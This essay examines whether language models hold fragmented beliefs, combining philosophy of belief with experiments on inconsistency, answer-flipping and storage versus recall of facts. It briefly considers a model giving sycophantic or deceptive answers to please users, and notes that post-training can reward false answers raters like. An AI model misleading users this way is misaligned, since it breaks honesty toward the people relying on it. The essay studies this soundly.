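# Do language models hold fragmented beliefs that vary with context and domain?

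## What it means to say that a language model believes something

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on top of these networks. People often describe chatbots as having beliefs, saying that one knows Paris is the capital of France, or thinks a shop closes at six when it closes at five. A person who believes the shop closes at six will say so on Monday and on Tuesday, in French and in English, and may well turn up at half past five, but language models are often less consistent.

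*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered factual questions on their own and after a text that set up an "opposite day", the children's game of saying the reverse of what is true. Gemma answered 99.0% of the questions correctly without the game and 11.8% with it. This drop is not a sign that Gemma had lost its knowledge of the facts. The game explains the wrong answers, and when a question has only two possible answers, scoring that far below 50% requires some knowledge of the right one.

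Other cases involve no game. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on problems about what is probable, varying the form of the question while holding the logic fixed. With the wording "does it not follow that", 21 of the models scored at least 10 points lower than with other negated wordings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored at least 60 points lower. The models may have taken the phrase as English speakers often do, as a rhetorical way of inviting a yes, or they may be able to draw the inference only under some wordings. We can't tell which from the scores alone. When a model gives incompatible answers to what is in substance one question, which answer, if any, reports what it believes?

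Yanai Elazar and colleagues ran an early test of this kind of disagreement in 2021. They had language models complete several paraphrases of the same factual statement and found that the completions often conflicted. The same year, Peter Hase and colleagues asked whether language models have beliefs at all, and tested the models for consistency under paraphrase and logical entailment.

### How a model produces an answer

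The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input into output. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network then computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. In an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026), the network might give "mat" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one after "The cat sat on the". The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. Apart from the weights learned in training, only that text can influence the answer. The context window, which is the stretch of text the network can take in at once, holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the part of the answer already written.

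A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which each layer then revises using the tokens before it. The word "manganese" therefore comes to be represented by different numbers depending on what precedes it. No step looks up a fact in a table and then puts it into words, so two phrasings of a question lead to the same answer only if training has made them do so.

The next token is usually sampled, which means that the software draws it at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. A model that gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30% will produce both if the same prompt is repeated often enough. The rate at which a model's answers differ under exact repetition is its noise floor, and anyone who claims that a change of language or wording altered the answer has to show a difference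 larger than that. Agreement across repeated trials is also a poor direct measure of a model's confidence, because the user can change the temperature. Millière and Buckner (2026) attribute this objection to Keeling and Street in their survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*.

Training sets a language model's weights in two stages. Pretraining on trillions of words produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and ratings that favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Both stages matter for belief. People who disagree with one another wrote the pretraining text, so to predict it well, the model has to continue each person's text as that person would. Post-training then makes one voice dominant, but it does so by rewarding answers that raters like,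 which can be false.

Many current models also write intermediate text, called thinking, before the final answer. This text enters the context window like any other text and can change what follows, so a model may answer a question correctly only when it uses thinking. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the content and logical validity of the intermediate text had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct, which is evidence against reading the thinking as the model's real opinion.

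The weights do not change while people use the model, and a new session carries nothing over from earlier ones unless the surrounding software adds notes from them. A researcher can therefore ask the same question thousands of times in different words, each time in a new session, without earlier answers influencing later ones. Psychologists cannot do this with human subjects, who may remember their earlier answers and try to stay consistent with them.

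### What would count as a belief

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt with their atomic numbers (25, 26 and 27), and ended with the correct answer, cobalt. At other times it simply got the question right or simply got it wrong. Whether the model believed that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have long disagreed about this.

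Interpretationists start from the fact that people talk about beliefs to explain and predict what others do. Daniel Dennett, the best-known of them, describes an "intentional stance", in which an observer attributes beliefs and desires to a system, assumes that it will act rationally on them, and checks whether the resulting predictions are correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a woman who boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls. An observer can make sense of all this by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming. Dennett thinks there is no further fact to discover behind such a pattern, and he accepts that a good enough chess computer therefore has beliefs.

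An interpretationist asks whether some attribution of beliefs and desires to a language model predicts its output. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's various outputs fit a single underlying belief state from which an observer could predict them. The paper concludes that attributing beliefs can be a useful abstraction. It covers only one-off decision problems, and it grants that a skeptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

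This account is most vulnerable to inconsistent answers, since no belief about manganese predicts iron in the first line and cobalt in the last. Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and they sketch two ways around it. In the first, every session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, so the believer is an instance (the weights together with one particular text) rather than the model itself. In the second, the model has one steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it says whatever serves that goal. But unless something besides the answers shows what the model believes, defenders of the second proposal can explain any inconsistency as lying. It is also hard to see how starting with iron would have pleased anyone. An interpretationist could instead say that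 two incompatible interpretations fit the behavior equally well and that there is no fact about which is right, a possibility that Dennett and Donald Davidson both allow.

Dispositionalists also look at outward patterns, but they identify the belief with the pattern itself. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as a believer typically would, across a wide range of situations. Schwitzgebel calls his version superficialism and compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her talkative, but her extraversion consists in how she tends to behave and feel. A creature with the same tendencies would be just as extraverted, even if its insides were quite different. The dispositions he lists include conscious ones, such as feeling surprised when the belief turns out false. Since nobody knows whether machines have conscious dispositions, he introduces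 the term "belief*", which leaves them out.

Schwitzgebel holds that a language model has a belief* only if it consistently states the proposition when asked about it and frequently mentions it when it is relevant to something else. The model should rarely assert the opposite or write as though it did not know it. When the proposition plainly implies something relevant to the text at hand, the model should commonly draw that conclusion. This pattern must stay fairly stable until new evidence arrives. He judges that the models of early 2025 met these conditions for widely shared knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not for manganese or for whether waffles are better than eggs. On the waffle question, ChatGPT 4.5 took one side, then the other, and sometimes declined to choose.

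In experiments from 2026, models still had trouble meeting the harder requirements. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) gave models questions and their negations in separate prompts, and the models often gave the same answer to both, which amounts to asserting a proposition and its opposite. When they did change the answer, the new one was still of the right type, such as a person for a person or a sport for a sport, between 87.2% and 97.8% of the time.

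*Who Flips?* (2026) uses the clean start of each session to test stability. The experimenters first collected a model's reasoning for a wrong option. In a fresh session, the same model or a different one answered the question, and if the answer was right, they showed it that reasoning. Seven frontier models gave up correct answers at rates from 17.5% to 97.3%. An argument is some evidence, so some flipping is compatible with belief*, but a model near the top of that range can hardly be said to hold its answers stably. Every model also flipped more often when told that the argument was its own from an earlier session, by 7.1 percentage points on average.

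On a dispositionalist account, a subject can have only some of the dispositions that make up a belief. Schwitzgebel's *In Between* (2001) argues that people are often in such states, where it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't. His example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* is someone who sincerely asserts that all races are intellectually equal but is disposed to act as though they were not. On his view, no deeper fact beyond this mixed pattern settles what the person really believes. Claude's relation to cobalt would be a case of the same kind, and there would be no fact about which of its two answers was the real one.

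He would also count a language model as an in-between believer for a separate reason. If the model has no conscious experience, it lacks part of the pattern, however consistent its answers are. It can then be a perfect believer* and still fall short of belief in the ordinary sense. Experiments on consistency provide evidence only about belief*.

"In between" is a fair description, but it doesn't let us predict when the model will answer iron and when cobalt. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue more generally that Schwitzgebel's repairs to dispositionalism fail. A rival explanation of many in-between cases is that the belief is present but can't be retrieved at that moment, as when someone remembers an old neighbor's name an hour after a conversation ends.

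This diagnosis comes naturally to representationalists, who think a belief is an internal state that stands for something and plays the right role in the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, gives it no thought for several days, and then mentions it to a daughter while they watch a video about molluscs. The stored representation became active and helped cause the remark. To count as a belief, it must also be available for drawing inferences and deciding what to do.

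Inconsistency is less of a problem on this view, because a stored item can fail to be recalled. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) notes that people can access some beliefs more easily than others and that different prompts trigger recall differently. In a language model, the stored item would be in the weights, and recalling it would correspond to a pattern of activation, the temporary internal numbers that a particular prompt produces. Claude might then have stored the right element all along and needed the written-out list to recall it. Or it might have stored two conflicting items, with the prompt's wording determining which one it used. The reply alone is consistent with both hypotheses about the network's internals.

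Testing whether a model represents something requires looking inside the network. Millière and Buckner give two conditions for saying that it does: an internal state has to carry the information, and the model has to use it. In their example, grammatical number, researchers test the first condition by training a probe, a simple classifier, to read off from the activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. To test the second, they erase the information about number and check whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong, as it did when researchers tried this. Nobody can do this to a human brain with comparable precision, and Goldstein and Levinstein think this access to models makes it easier for representationalists than for interpretationists to make progress on the question of belief.

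But representationalists still face instability in another form. A representation of cobalt's position might guide a model's answer under one wording of a question but not under another, which leaves it unclear whether the representation plays the role of a belief. Representationalism does not specify how many situations a state must guide, so its defenders need behavioral evidence from many contexts, as everyone else does. They can add an explanation of why the behavior varies.

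### Studying belief without settling whether models have minds

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan warns in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that the better language models mimic human language, the more human they seem, and that words like "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make the illusion worse. He recommends that people keep reminding themselves how these systems work. In the manganese example, "iron" was a likely enough word at the start of the reply, and "cobalt" was a likely word after a list of atomic numbers. This description fits the inconsistent answers without referring to belief.

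Millière and Buckner point out that skeptics can commit a fallacy when they reason that, because training rewarded a network for predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does. A description of neurons firing likewise doesn't show that people have no opinions. This objection to the inference is right, but Shanahan's warning still applies, because the word "believes" leads readers to expect stability and sound inference, which a given model may not have. Anyone who uses the word should give some evidence that attributing beliefs to a model helps predict behavior that a description in terms of likely continuations would miss.

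Researchers can gather that evidence without first deciding whether a language model has a mind. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes the term "quasi-belief". A system quasi-believes something if its behavior can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of a system which believes it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only stipulating what a new word means and makes no claim about whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He admits that the definition requires little, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape. This is an advantage for research, because researchers can find out by repeated questioning whether Claude quasi-believes that cobalt is two places from manganese. For work on the inside of networks, his *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025)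 offers a companion notion, "generalized propositional attitudes", which also lets researchers avoid some of the debate over whether AI systems have minds.

In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Benjamin Congdon (2025) argues that we gain too little from the notion of quasi-belief. A model's quasi-beliefs invert as soon as it is told to play a villain, and a state that a single prompt can reverse looks to him like "a hyper-contextual prediction" and not like psychology. As it stands, this objection would also count against human beliefs. People who play villains, or opposite day, also assert things they normally deny, and a sensible interpreter makes allowance for the game. Congdon himself grants that a few attitudes persist across contexts, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare.

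He is right that a quasi-belief is of little use to anyone who does not know the circumstances in which it holds. The one about Paris holds in nearly all circumstances, but in 2025 the one about cobalt held at some times and not at others, under circumstances that looked the same. A model's answers could also differ from one kind of situation to another but stay steady within each. This would happen if different bodies of information guided the model in different situations and were never fully combined. Philosophers who find this in people call it fragmented belief.

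## Philosophical models of fragmented belief and the evidence they require

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis writes that he once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. He later came to think that both run roughly northeast–southwest.

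Lewis doesn't say how he behaved in the meantime, but Andy Egan imagines it in *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021). When someone on Nassau Street asks which way is north, Egan's Lewis points at right angles to the street. When someone on the train asks him, he points along the tracks. Wherever he is, he says that the street and the tracks run parallel, and he walks at right angles to both to get from one to the other.

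Philosophers usually use unified models of belief, in which one set of beliefs or one assignment of probabilities explains everything a person does on the basis of belief at a given time. Frank Ramsey described belief as a map by which we steer, and a unified model gives each person a single map. No consistent map of Princeton can explain both how Lewis points on the street and how he points on the train. If we give him a map on which the tracks and the street both run north–south, we have to say that his beliefs don't explain how he points on Nassau Street, although he points there as deliberately as he does on the train.

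Egan argues that allowing the map to be inconsistent, with all three beliefs on it, does little to repair the unified model. Lewis didn't act like a man who thought that Princeton was geometrically impossible. It is hard to say what such a man would do, but he might pick directions at random or read up on non-standard geometry. Lewis got around confidently, using one consistent picture of the town on the street and another on the train. A single inconsistent set of beliefs contains the same three propositions in both places. It leaves out when each belief guides him, so it gives us no reason to expect him to point differently in each place.

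The same gap appears when a person's beliefs don't conflict. When someone asks Egan's character Lucille for the name of the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, she hesitates and says she doesn't know. When someone asks her whether the name was Gretl, she nods and says, "Yes, of course." Both questions call for the same piece of information. No single probability for "Gretl" explains both responses, since a high one would lead her to answer the first question readily, a low one would keep her from confirming the name, and a middling one would make her hesitate over both.

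Another real case comes from a friend of Egan's, who was watching a movie during a thunderstorm when the power failed and the television went dark. The friend then went upstairs to check email on the computer, which did not turn on either. Going upstairs was deliberate, and it makes sense only if the friend expected the computer to work. Yet the friend would have thought it silly to ask whether a computer needs electricity. People who learn something new tend to be surprised, but Egan's friend was embarrassed, which suggests that the friend already had the information and failed to use it.

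### Separate belief states and access tables

Lewis thought his beliefs had come in overlapping fragments, and that "different fragments came into action in different situations". In one fragment, the street ran east–west; in another, the railroad ran north–south; and in both, the two ran parallel. On his account, a person believes whatever at least one fragment implies, so he believed each of these three claims but not their conjunction, which no single fragment implied. Lewis thinks this is how people get by with inconsistent beliefs. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but someone who never reasons from a mixture of fragments never draws the absurd conclusions.

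Robert Stalnaker held a similar view, on which a person can be in several belief states at once and different states can produce different parts of the person's behavior. Both philosophers modeled a belief state as the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, that are compatible with what the person believes. On that model, anyone who believes P and "if P then Q" automatically believes Q, and nobody can believe a contradiction without ruling out every possibility. Real people's beliefs as a whole don't follow these rules, but if a person has several belief states, each one can.

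Egan replaces the single map with an atlas, an image he borrows from Seth Yalcin. But we can't predict what Lewis will do just from a list of the maps in his atlas. Someone who used Lewis's street map on the train and his train map on the street would have the same atlas but would point differently from Lewis in both places. Adding the person's location isn't enough either. In a case Egan adapts from Stalnaker, Ron plays expert chess in a common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. He does both from the same chair, so we can identify the body of information guiding him only by his task.

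Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, record this in an access table. Each row pairs an elicitation condition (for them, a choice situation a person may face) with the information available to the person in that condition. Lucille's table would have two rows. For a language model, the condition has to include the wording, language, preceding text, task and answer format.

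| Elicitation condition | Information available to Lucille |
|---|---|
| Someone asks, "What was the name of the youngest von Trapp child?" | No relevant information about the name |
| Someone asks, "Was the youngest von Trapp child's name Gretl?" | The youngest von Trapp child's name was Gretl |

Together with what she wants, each row yields a prediction. If Lucille wants to answer truthfully, she will plead ignorance when the question is open and say yes when it contains the name. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo put an assignment of probabilities in each row, so that ordinary decision theory applies row by row. In condition *c*, the rational choice is the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

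EU*c*(*a*) = Σ*s* P*c*(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

Here *s* ranges over the ways things might be, P*c*(*s*) is the probability of *s* in row *c*, and U(*a*, *s*) is how good doing *a* is if *s* is the case. Suppose a quiz pays Lucille $10 for a correct name and charges her $10 for a wrong one. If her best candidate has a probability of 0.2 when the question is open, a guess is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −$6, and she should pass. If "Gretl" has a probability of 0.95 once she hears it, betting on it is worth $9. This model differs from the standard theory only in that the probabilities depend on the condition.

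Elga and Rayo argue that a description of Lucille's beliefs must include the conditions under which she expresses them. Lucille is a witness who picks bearded men out of police lineups but describes a beardless face to the sketch artist. If we say she believes the culprit had a beard, we get her sketches wrong. We can't call her undecided either, because she is confident both times. Saying that she believes both things doesn't distinguish her from a witness with the reverse habits, who picks beardless men and describes bearded ones, even though the two will make opposite choices at the next lineup.

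A defender of the unified model might reply that Lucille forms a new belief each time, and had no view about the name until the question about Gretl gave her one. Elga and Rayo consider this reply for a similar character, Jack, who can give his neighbor's apartment number when he hears her name but cannot give her name when he hears the number. They ask what about Jack, before he was asked, made the answer come so easily. If nothing did, his memories are not part of his state of mind. If a memory did, the theory has to specify which memories he can recall in which conditions, and that specification is an access table.

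Elga and Rayo don't claim that the rows of an access table correspond to parts of the mind. They borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to book buyers who care only that a book ships quickly, not whether it comes from a warehouse or is printed on demand. This neutrality makes access tables convenient for studying language models, because a researcher can fill one in from a model's answers alone. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal discuss a related view, on which belief is a relation between a person, a question and an answer. They argue that this view solves some of the problems about logical consequence but faces other, closely related ones.

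### Fragments as separate stores in the mind

Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, make the stronger claim that the human mind really does keep information in separate data structures and can open one without the others. They reject a picture they call the Web, in which a person's beliefs sit in one database, all of it guides every decision, and a change to one belief adjusts the rest. On their view, the mind repairs contradictions inside a fragment but can leave P in one fragment and not-P in another. New information normally changes only the fragment in use. Several fragments can hold copies of the same belief, and the beliefs with the most copies are the hardest to dislodge.

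Part of their evidence comes from conditioning. A dog learns in one room that a bell means food. In another room, experimenters ring the bell without food until the dog stops salivating. When the dog returns to the original room, the bell makes it salivate again. People show the same effect. If the later training had erased the association, returning to the original room could not have brought it back. But a single store that recorded the room along with the bell would produce the same result, so the experiment is stronger evidence against erasure than for separate stores.

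They also cite a 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert about a fictitious warehouse fire. Participants read thirteen messages, one at a time. The fifth mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire started, and the next message withdrew this. After a ten-minute distraction, 90% of those who saw the correction still referred to the paint or gas when answering questions, for example by blaming burning paint for toxic fumes. Of those who received the correction immediately, over 90% could also recall it. These people had taken in the correction but did not use it when answering questions about causes.

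The evidence from guessing is weaker. In a study by Vul and Pashler, people guessed what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States and later guessed again. The average of the two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess, especially when the guesses were three weeks apart. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that the guesses drew on different fragments. But averaging also reduces error if both guesses are random draws from one uncertain estimate. Language models sample their answers this way, so a similar result with a model would not be evidence of separate fragments.

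Behavioral experiments may not be able to show whether a mind has two stores or one store that it can only partly search at any moment. In a footnote, Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that they have no idea how to distinguish the two. They don't think the difference matters much, because they define stores by their patterns of access. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* draws a related distinction between dividing a person's information into several states and explaining limited access by how the mind processes its representations.

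Their theory makes one prediction that an access table does not. If something activates two conflicting fragments together, the fragments should merge, and the weaker belief should be deleted or moved into its own fragment. They call this speculative, but it is easy to test. One could remind Lewis of Nassau Street while he is on the train, ask him to draw the street and the railroad on one sheet of paper, and check whether his beliefs still conflict.

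For Lewis and Stalnaker, a fragment is a consistent belief state that makes sense of some of what a person does. Elga and Rayo's counterpart is a row of an access table, while Bendaña and Mandelbaum mean a piece of mental machinery that psychologists could discover. A language model's answers are enough to support an access table, but the claim that it has separate stores needs evidence from inside the network or from how it learns.

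These philosophers also differ on whether fragmentation is a fault. Lewis treats it as a useful way to contain errors until one finds them. According to *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, rationality requires ordinary people to often think in ways that make their minds more unified, but it doesn't require them to see every consequence of what they believe. Egan goes further and argues that fragmentation can be better than the available alternative. A person with an unreliable way of forming beliefs may do well to keep the resulting beliefs separate from their others. If the evidence strongly supports P, someone who believes P in one fragment and suspends judgment in another is doing better than someone who uniformly believes the opposite. Having access to only some of one's beliefs at a time can also be efficient, since someone driving around Baltimore doesn't need their beliefs about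 New Brunswick. Bendaña and Mandelbaum mainly describe how minds work, though they do explain that people with contradictory beliefs can still act sensibly because those beliefs seldom become active together.

### The objection that fragments explain nothing

Aaron Norby, in *Against fragmentation* (2014), argues that talk of fragments only redescribes the behavior in figurative terms. In his example, a man called Magellan has inconsistent beliefs about Apple Street and Banana Street, much as Lewis had about Princeton. The fragmentationist predicts that Magellan will act as if P is true whenever the fragment containing P is active. But Norby thinks "active" here can only mean that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding what Magellan does. On that reading, the prediction is just that he is disposed to act as if P is true when he is disposed to act as if P is true.

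The fragmentationist could instead specify the circumstances that bring a belief to mind, such as a reminder, recent use or frequent rehearsal. Norby replies that the predictions would then depend entirely on these circumstances, and fragments would add nothing to them. He also doubts that fragments match any real division of memory. A picture of an octopus may bring to mind facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders, even though the same memory system handles both.

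A more modest theory might claim only that someone who believes P will act as if P in some circumstances. But many people who don't believe P also do this. Suppose a friend tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but for the sake of the conversation you go on talking as if it were. A theory of belief ought to distinguish this from believing that the tooth is gold.

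A theorist can also keep adding fragments until the model fits. In the 2004 blog post *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, Wolfgang Schwarz points out that if every calculation joined two fragments, nearly every mathematical belief would need its own fragment. Elga and Rayo accept that an access table with very finely divided conditions is only a list of dispositions. They ask for a compromise between accounting for as much of the behavior as possible and keeping the description reasonably systematic. Egan calls finding suitable constraints an open and urgent question.

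Norby is right about any access table that someone draws up after seeing the behavior, because a researcher could fit every answer a language model ever produced by giving each prompt its own row. But when he argues that the fragment adds nothing to the explanation, he overlooks how answers should change together. If boarding the train brings a whole body of information into use, it should change many of Lewis's answers at once, including where north is, where Montreal is, and on which side of the carriage the sun will set. A list that pairs cues with single answers gives no reason to expect this.

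Four conditions turn that reply into a test.

- The subject's answers are stable within a condition. Lewis points along the tracks every time he is on the train, and rewording the question a little makes no difference.
- A cue predicts the switch. The researcher names the cue in advance and then checks it on new questions and new occasions.
- The answers inside each condition cohere, including answers to questions that played no part in identifying the fragment. On the train, Lewis should expect the sun to set at right angles to the tracks.
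- Updates fail to spread between conditions. If a fellow passenger convinces Lewis that the tracks run northeast, he may go on pointing at right angles to Nassau Street the next day.

The last condition needs care with a language model because information doesn't carry over between sessions. A fact stated in one session will fail to reach another whether or not the model's beliefs are fragmented. Researchers have to train the new fact into the weights, or state it and then change the test condition within a single conversation. They should also check that the model adopted the fact in the condition where they introduced it, since otherwise its absence elsewhere isn't evidence of fragmentation.

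A claim of fragmentation fails if the answers within a condition are erratic, if the supposed cue stops working on new questions, or if the answers switch independently of one another. If a correction made in one condition changes the answers in every condition, a single body of information explains the result more simply. The additional rows in a table are justified only if they predict new answers better than a single row does.

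### Rival explanations of a changed answer

Even then, something other than fragmentation may explain the pattern. Schwarz treats fragmentation as a last resort. If a man says he is a vegetarian while eating a steak, you wonder what he means by "vegetarian" before you conclude that his beliefs are fragmented. The same caution applies to language models, for which there are at least six alternative explanations.

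Noise is the easiest explanation to check. Researchers should repeat each condition's exact prompt many times and test whether the difference between conditions is larger than the variation within them.

A subject that lacks a piece of information can seem to have it when the question suggests the answer. Lucille's "yes" to Gretl would mean little if she also said yes to Brigitta and Heidi. Researchers can check for this by offering wrong answers in the same form and looking for a condition in which the subject does clearly better than chance. If there is none, the subject probably lacks the information. A subject can also have all the facts but be unable to work out what follows from them. In *Logical omniscience* (2026), Schwarz observes that people can often put together two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, and that the fragmentation models he knows of don't account for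 this. If a subject still fails when the question supplies the facts, the difficulty probably lies in reasoning rather than in access to the facts.

Sometimes the subject understands the question differently in the two conditions. Schwarz imagines walking around in a T-shirt, confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but saying that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. These are the same temperature, but he doesn't know how the Fahrenheit scale works. To test for this, a researcher can define the doubtful term or ask the subject to restate the question in each condition. If the answers agree once both versions clearly mean the same thing, the subject's beliefs about the world did not conflict.

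Pretence is harder to rule out, because a good actor is stable, responds to cues and stays consistent. But the actor still has access to the truth and uses it when it matters. If Lewis were offered a hundred dollars on the train to point north, he would point along the tracks, because he has no better information available there. Someone who was only pretending would stop and collect the money. The equivalent test for a language model is to ask it to step out of the role, or to set a task that it can complete only by using the true answer. Neither is decisive on its own, because the new instruction also changes the elicitation condition and might bring a different fragment into use.

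A subject that answers differently under a new condition may also have changed its mind, because the condition may contain evidence. Egan mostly avoids this problem by choosing dispositions that a person has at the same time. Lewis is disposed to point along the tracks when on the train even before he boards it. An experimenter can switch the condition and then switch it back. The original answer should return if the condition had activated a different fragment, but not if the subject had changed its mind. For a language model, the evidence has to stay in the context window throughout, because removing it would remove the reason for the new belief. Replacing the evidence with irrelevant text of the same length also helps. If the answer changes just as much, the evidence was not responsible.

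Finally, the conflicting answers may come from more than one believer. Two people who share an email account and write at different hours would pass all four tests. Their answers would be stable, the time of day would predict which answers appeared, each person would be coherent, and news that reached one need not reach the other. Egan asks when we should say that several agents take turns controlling one body, and he finds no clear boundary. One relevant test is whether the parts can reconcile their views. When Lewis noticed the conflict in his beliefs about Princeton, he settled on one view. The two people sharing the account could also compare notes and agree, but each might instead keep their own opinion, knowing that the other's is different. For language models, the same answers can count as fragmented belief or as ordinary disagreement, depending on whether the supposed believer is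 the set of weights, one conversation, or a character in it.

### How much of the variation a condition explains

A calculation helps with the noise problem but does little for the others. In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher puts the same yes-or-no question to two language models, asking each 1,000 times in condition A and 1,000 times in condition B. One model answers yes 95% of the time in A and 10% in B, while the other answers yes 55% of the time in A and 45% in B.

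If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, answers with a yes rate of *p* have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The 95/10 model's overall yes rate is 52.5%, so its total variance is 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.249. The variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 within A and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 within B, for an average of 0.069. The remaining 0.181, about 72% of the total, comes from the difference between the conditions.

| Yes in A | Yes in B | Total variance | Average variance within conditions | Variance between conditions | Share between conditions |
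|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.249 | 0.069 | 0.181 | 72% |
| 55% | 45% | 0.250 | 0.2475 | 0.0025 | 1% |

With 1,000 answers in each condition, the gap between 55% and 45% is more than four standard errors, so a significance test would easily detect the condition's effect on the 55/45 model. But knowing the condition barely helps predict the model's next answer, and saying that one body of information guides it in A and another in B would exaggerate the difference.

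This kind of fragmentation, in which the model gives a firm and different answer in each condition, therefore requires a large share of the variance to lie between conditions. The researcher has to choose a question on which the supposed fragments disagree. Lewis's two maps both show the street and the tracks as parallel, so asking whether they are parallel would reveal no difference. The conditions also have to be equally frequent. If A made up only 1% of the trials, the share for the 95/10 model would drop from 72% to about 7%, although the model had not changed.

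The large share of variance between conditions isn't sufficient evidence of fragmented belief, because it shows only that the answers differ, not why. The 95/10 pattern could come from a model that misreads the question in B, has seen a persuasive argument there, or is playing a part. For Gemma's scores with and without the "opposite day" game, about 77% of the variance would lie between the two conditions if they were equally frequent. That is more than in the invented example, yet the rules of the game are enough to explain it.

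## Facts a model has stored but retrieves only for some questions

The English rock band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in 1991. A language model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but fail to answer which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A test that only counts right answers doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact or has stored it but couldn't retrieve it.

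*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the Oasis example to introduce WikiProfile, a set of test questions designed to tell these two failures apart.

### How WikiProfile separates storage from recall

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which is probably in every model's training data. Each fact links two things, such as a band and a club. A direct question names the one that comes first in the article and asks for the other, and a reverse question names the second and asks for the first. An automated pipeline wrote ten questions about each fact and used web search to discard questions with more than one right answer.

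- Two questions test encoding. The model sees the article's text up to the point where the answer would appear, and either continues the text or answers a direct question about it.
- Four questions test knowledge without the article. Two are direct and two are reverse, and each pair has one version close to the article's wording and one in everyday language.
- The other four are multiple-choice versions of the knowledge questions, with three wrong options each.

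Thirteen models answered every question eight times, which produced more than four million answers. Another model graded them, and a second grader agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample. A question's grade, *g*(*q*), is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. The two main definitions use a majority threshold:

- A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions.
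- A model knows a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four knowledge questions.

The researchers never let the model think during the encoding test, because it might then work out the answer from other facts. They measured knowledge both with and without thinking.

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of GPT-5 or Gemini 3, so this definition of encoding relies on behavior. If a model can supply "the Boardwalk" at the right point in an article about Oasis, it has probably stored the fact. But clues in the article may let a model guess the answer. The pipeline was meant to exclude guessable facts, but it relied on a model to identify them.

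The table gives each result as a percentage of all the facts.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without thinking | Encoded and known only with thinking | Encoded but not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of them, respectively. The small Gemma model had not stored most of the facts. The larger Gemma model had stored many more, but even with thinking it failed to retrieve nearly a third of all the facts.

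The definitions create some of this gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in at least one of two attempts, and as known if it succeeds in four out of four. If all questions were equally hard and a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each one, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. Those figures are close to GPT-5's. To show that recall depends on the question, we need to compare tests of equal difficulty.

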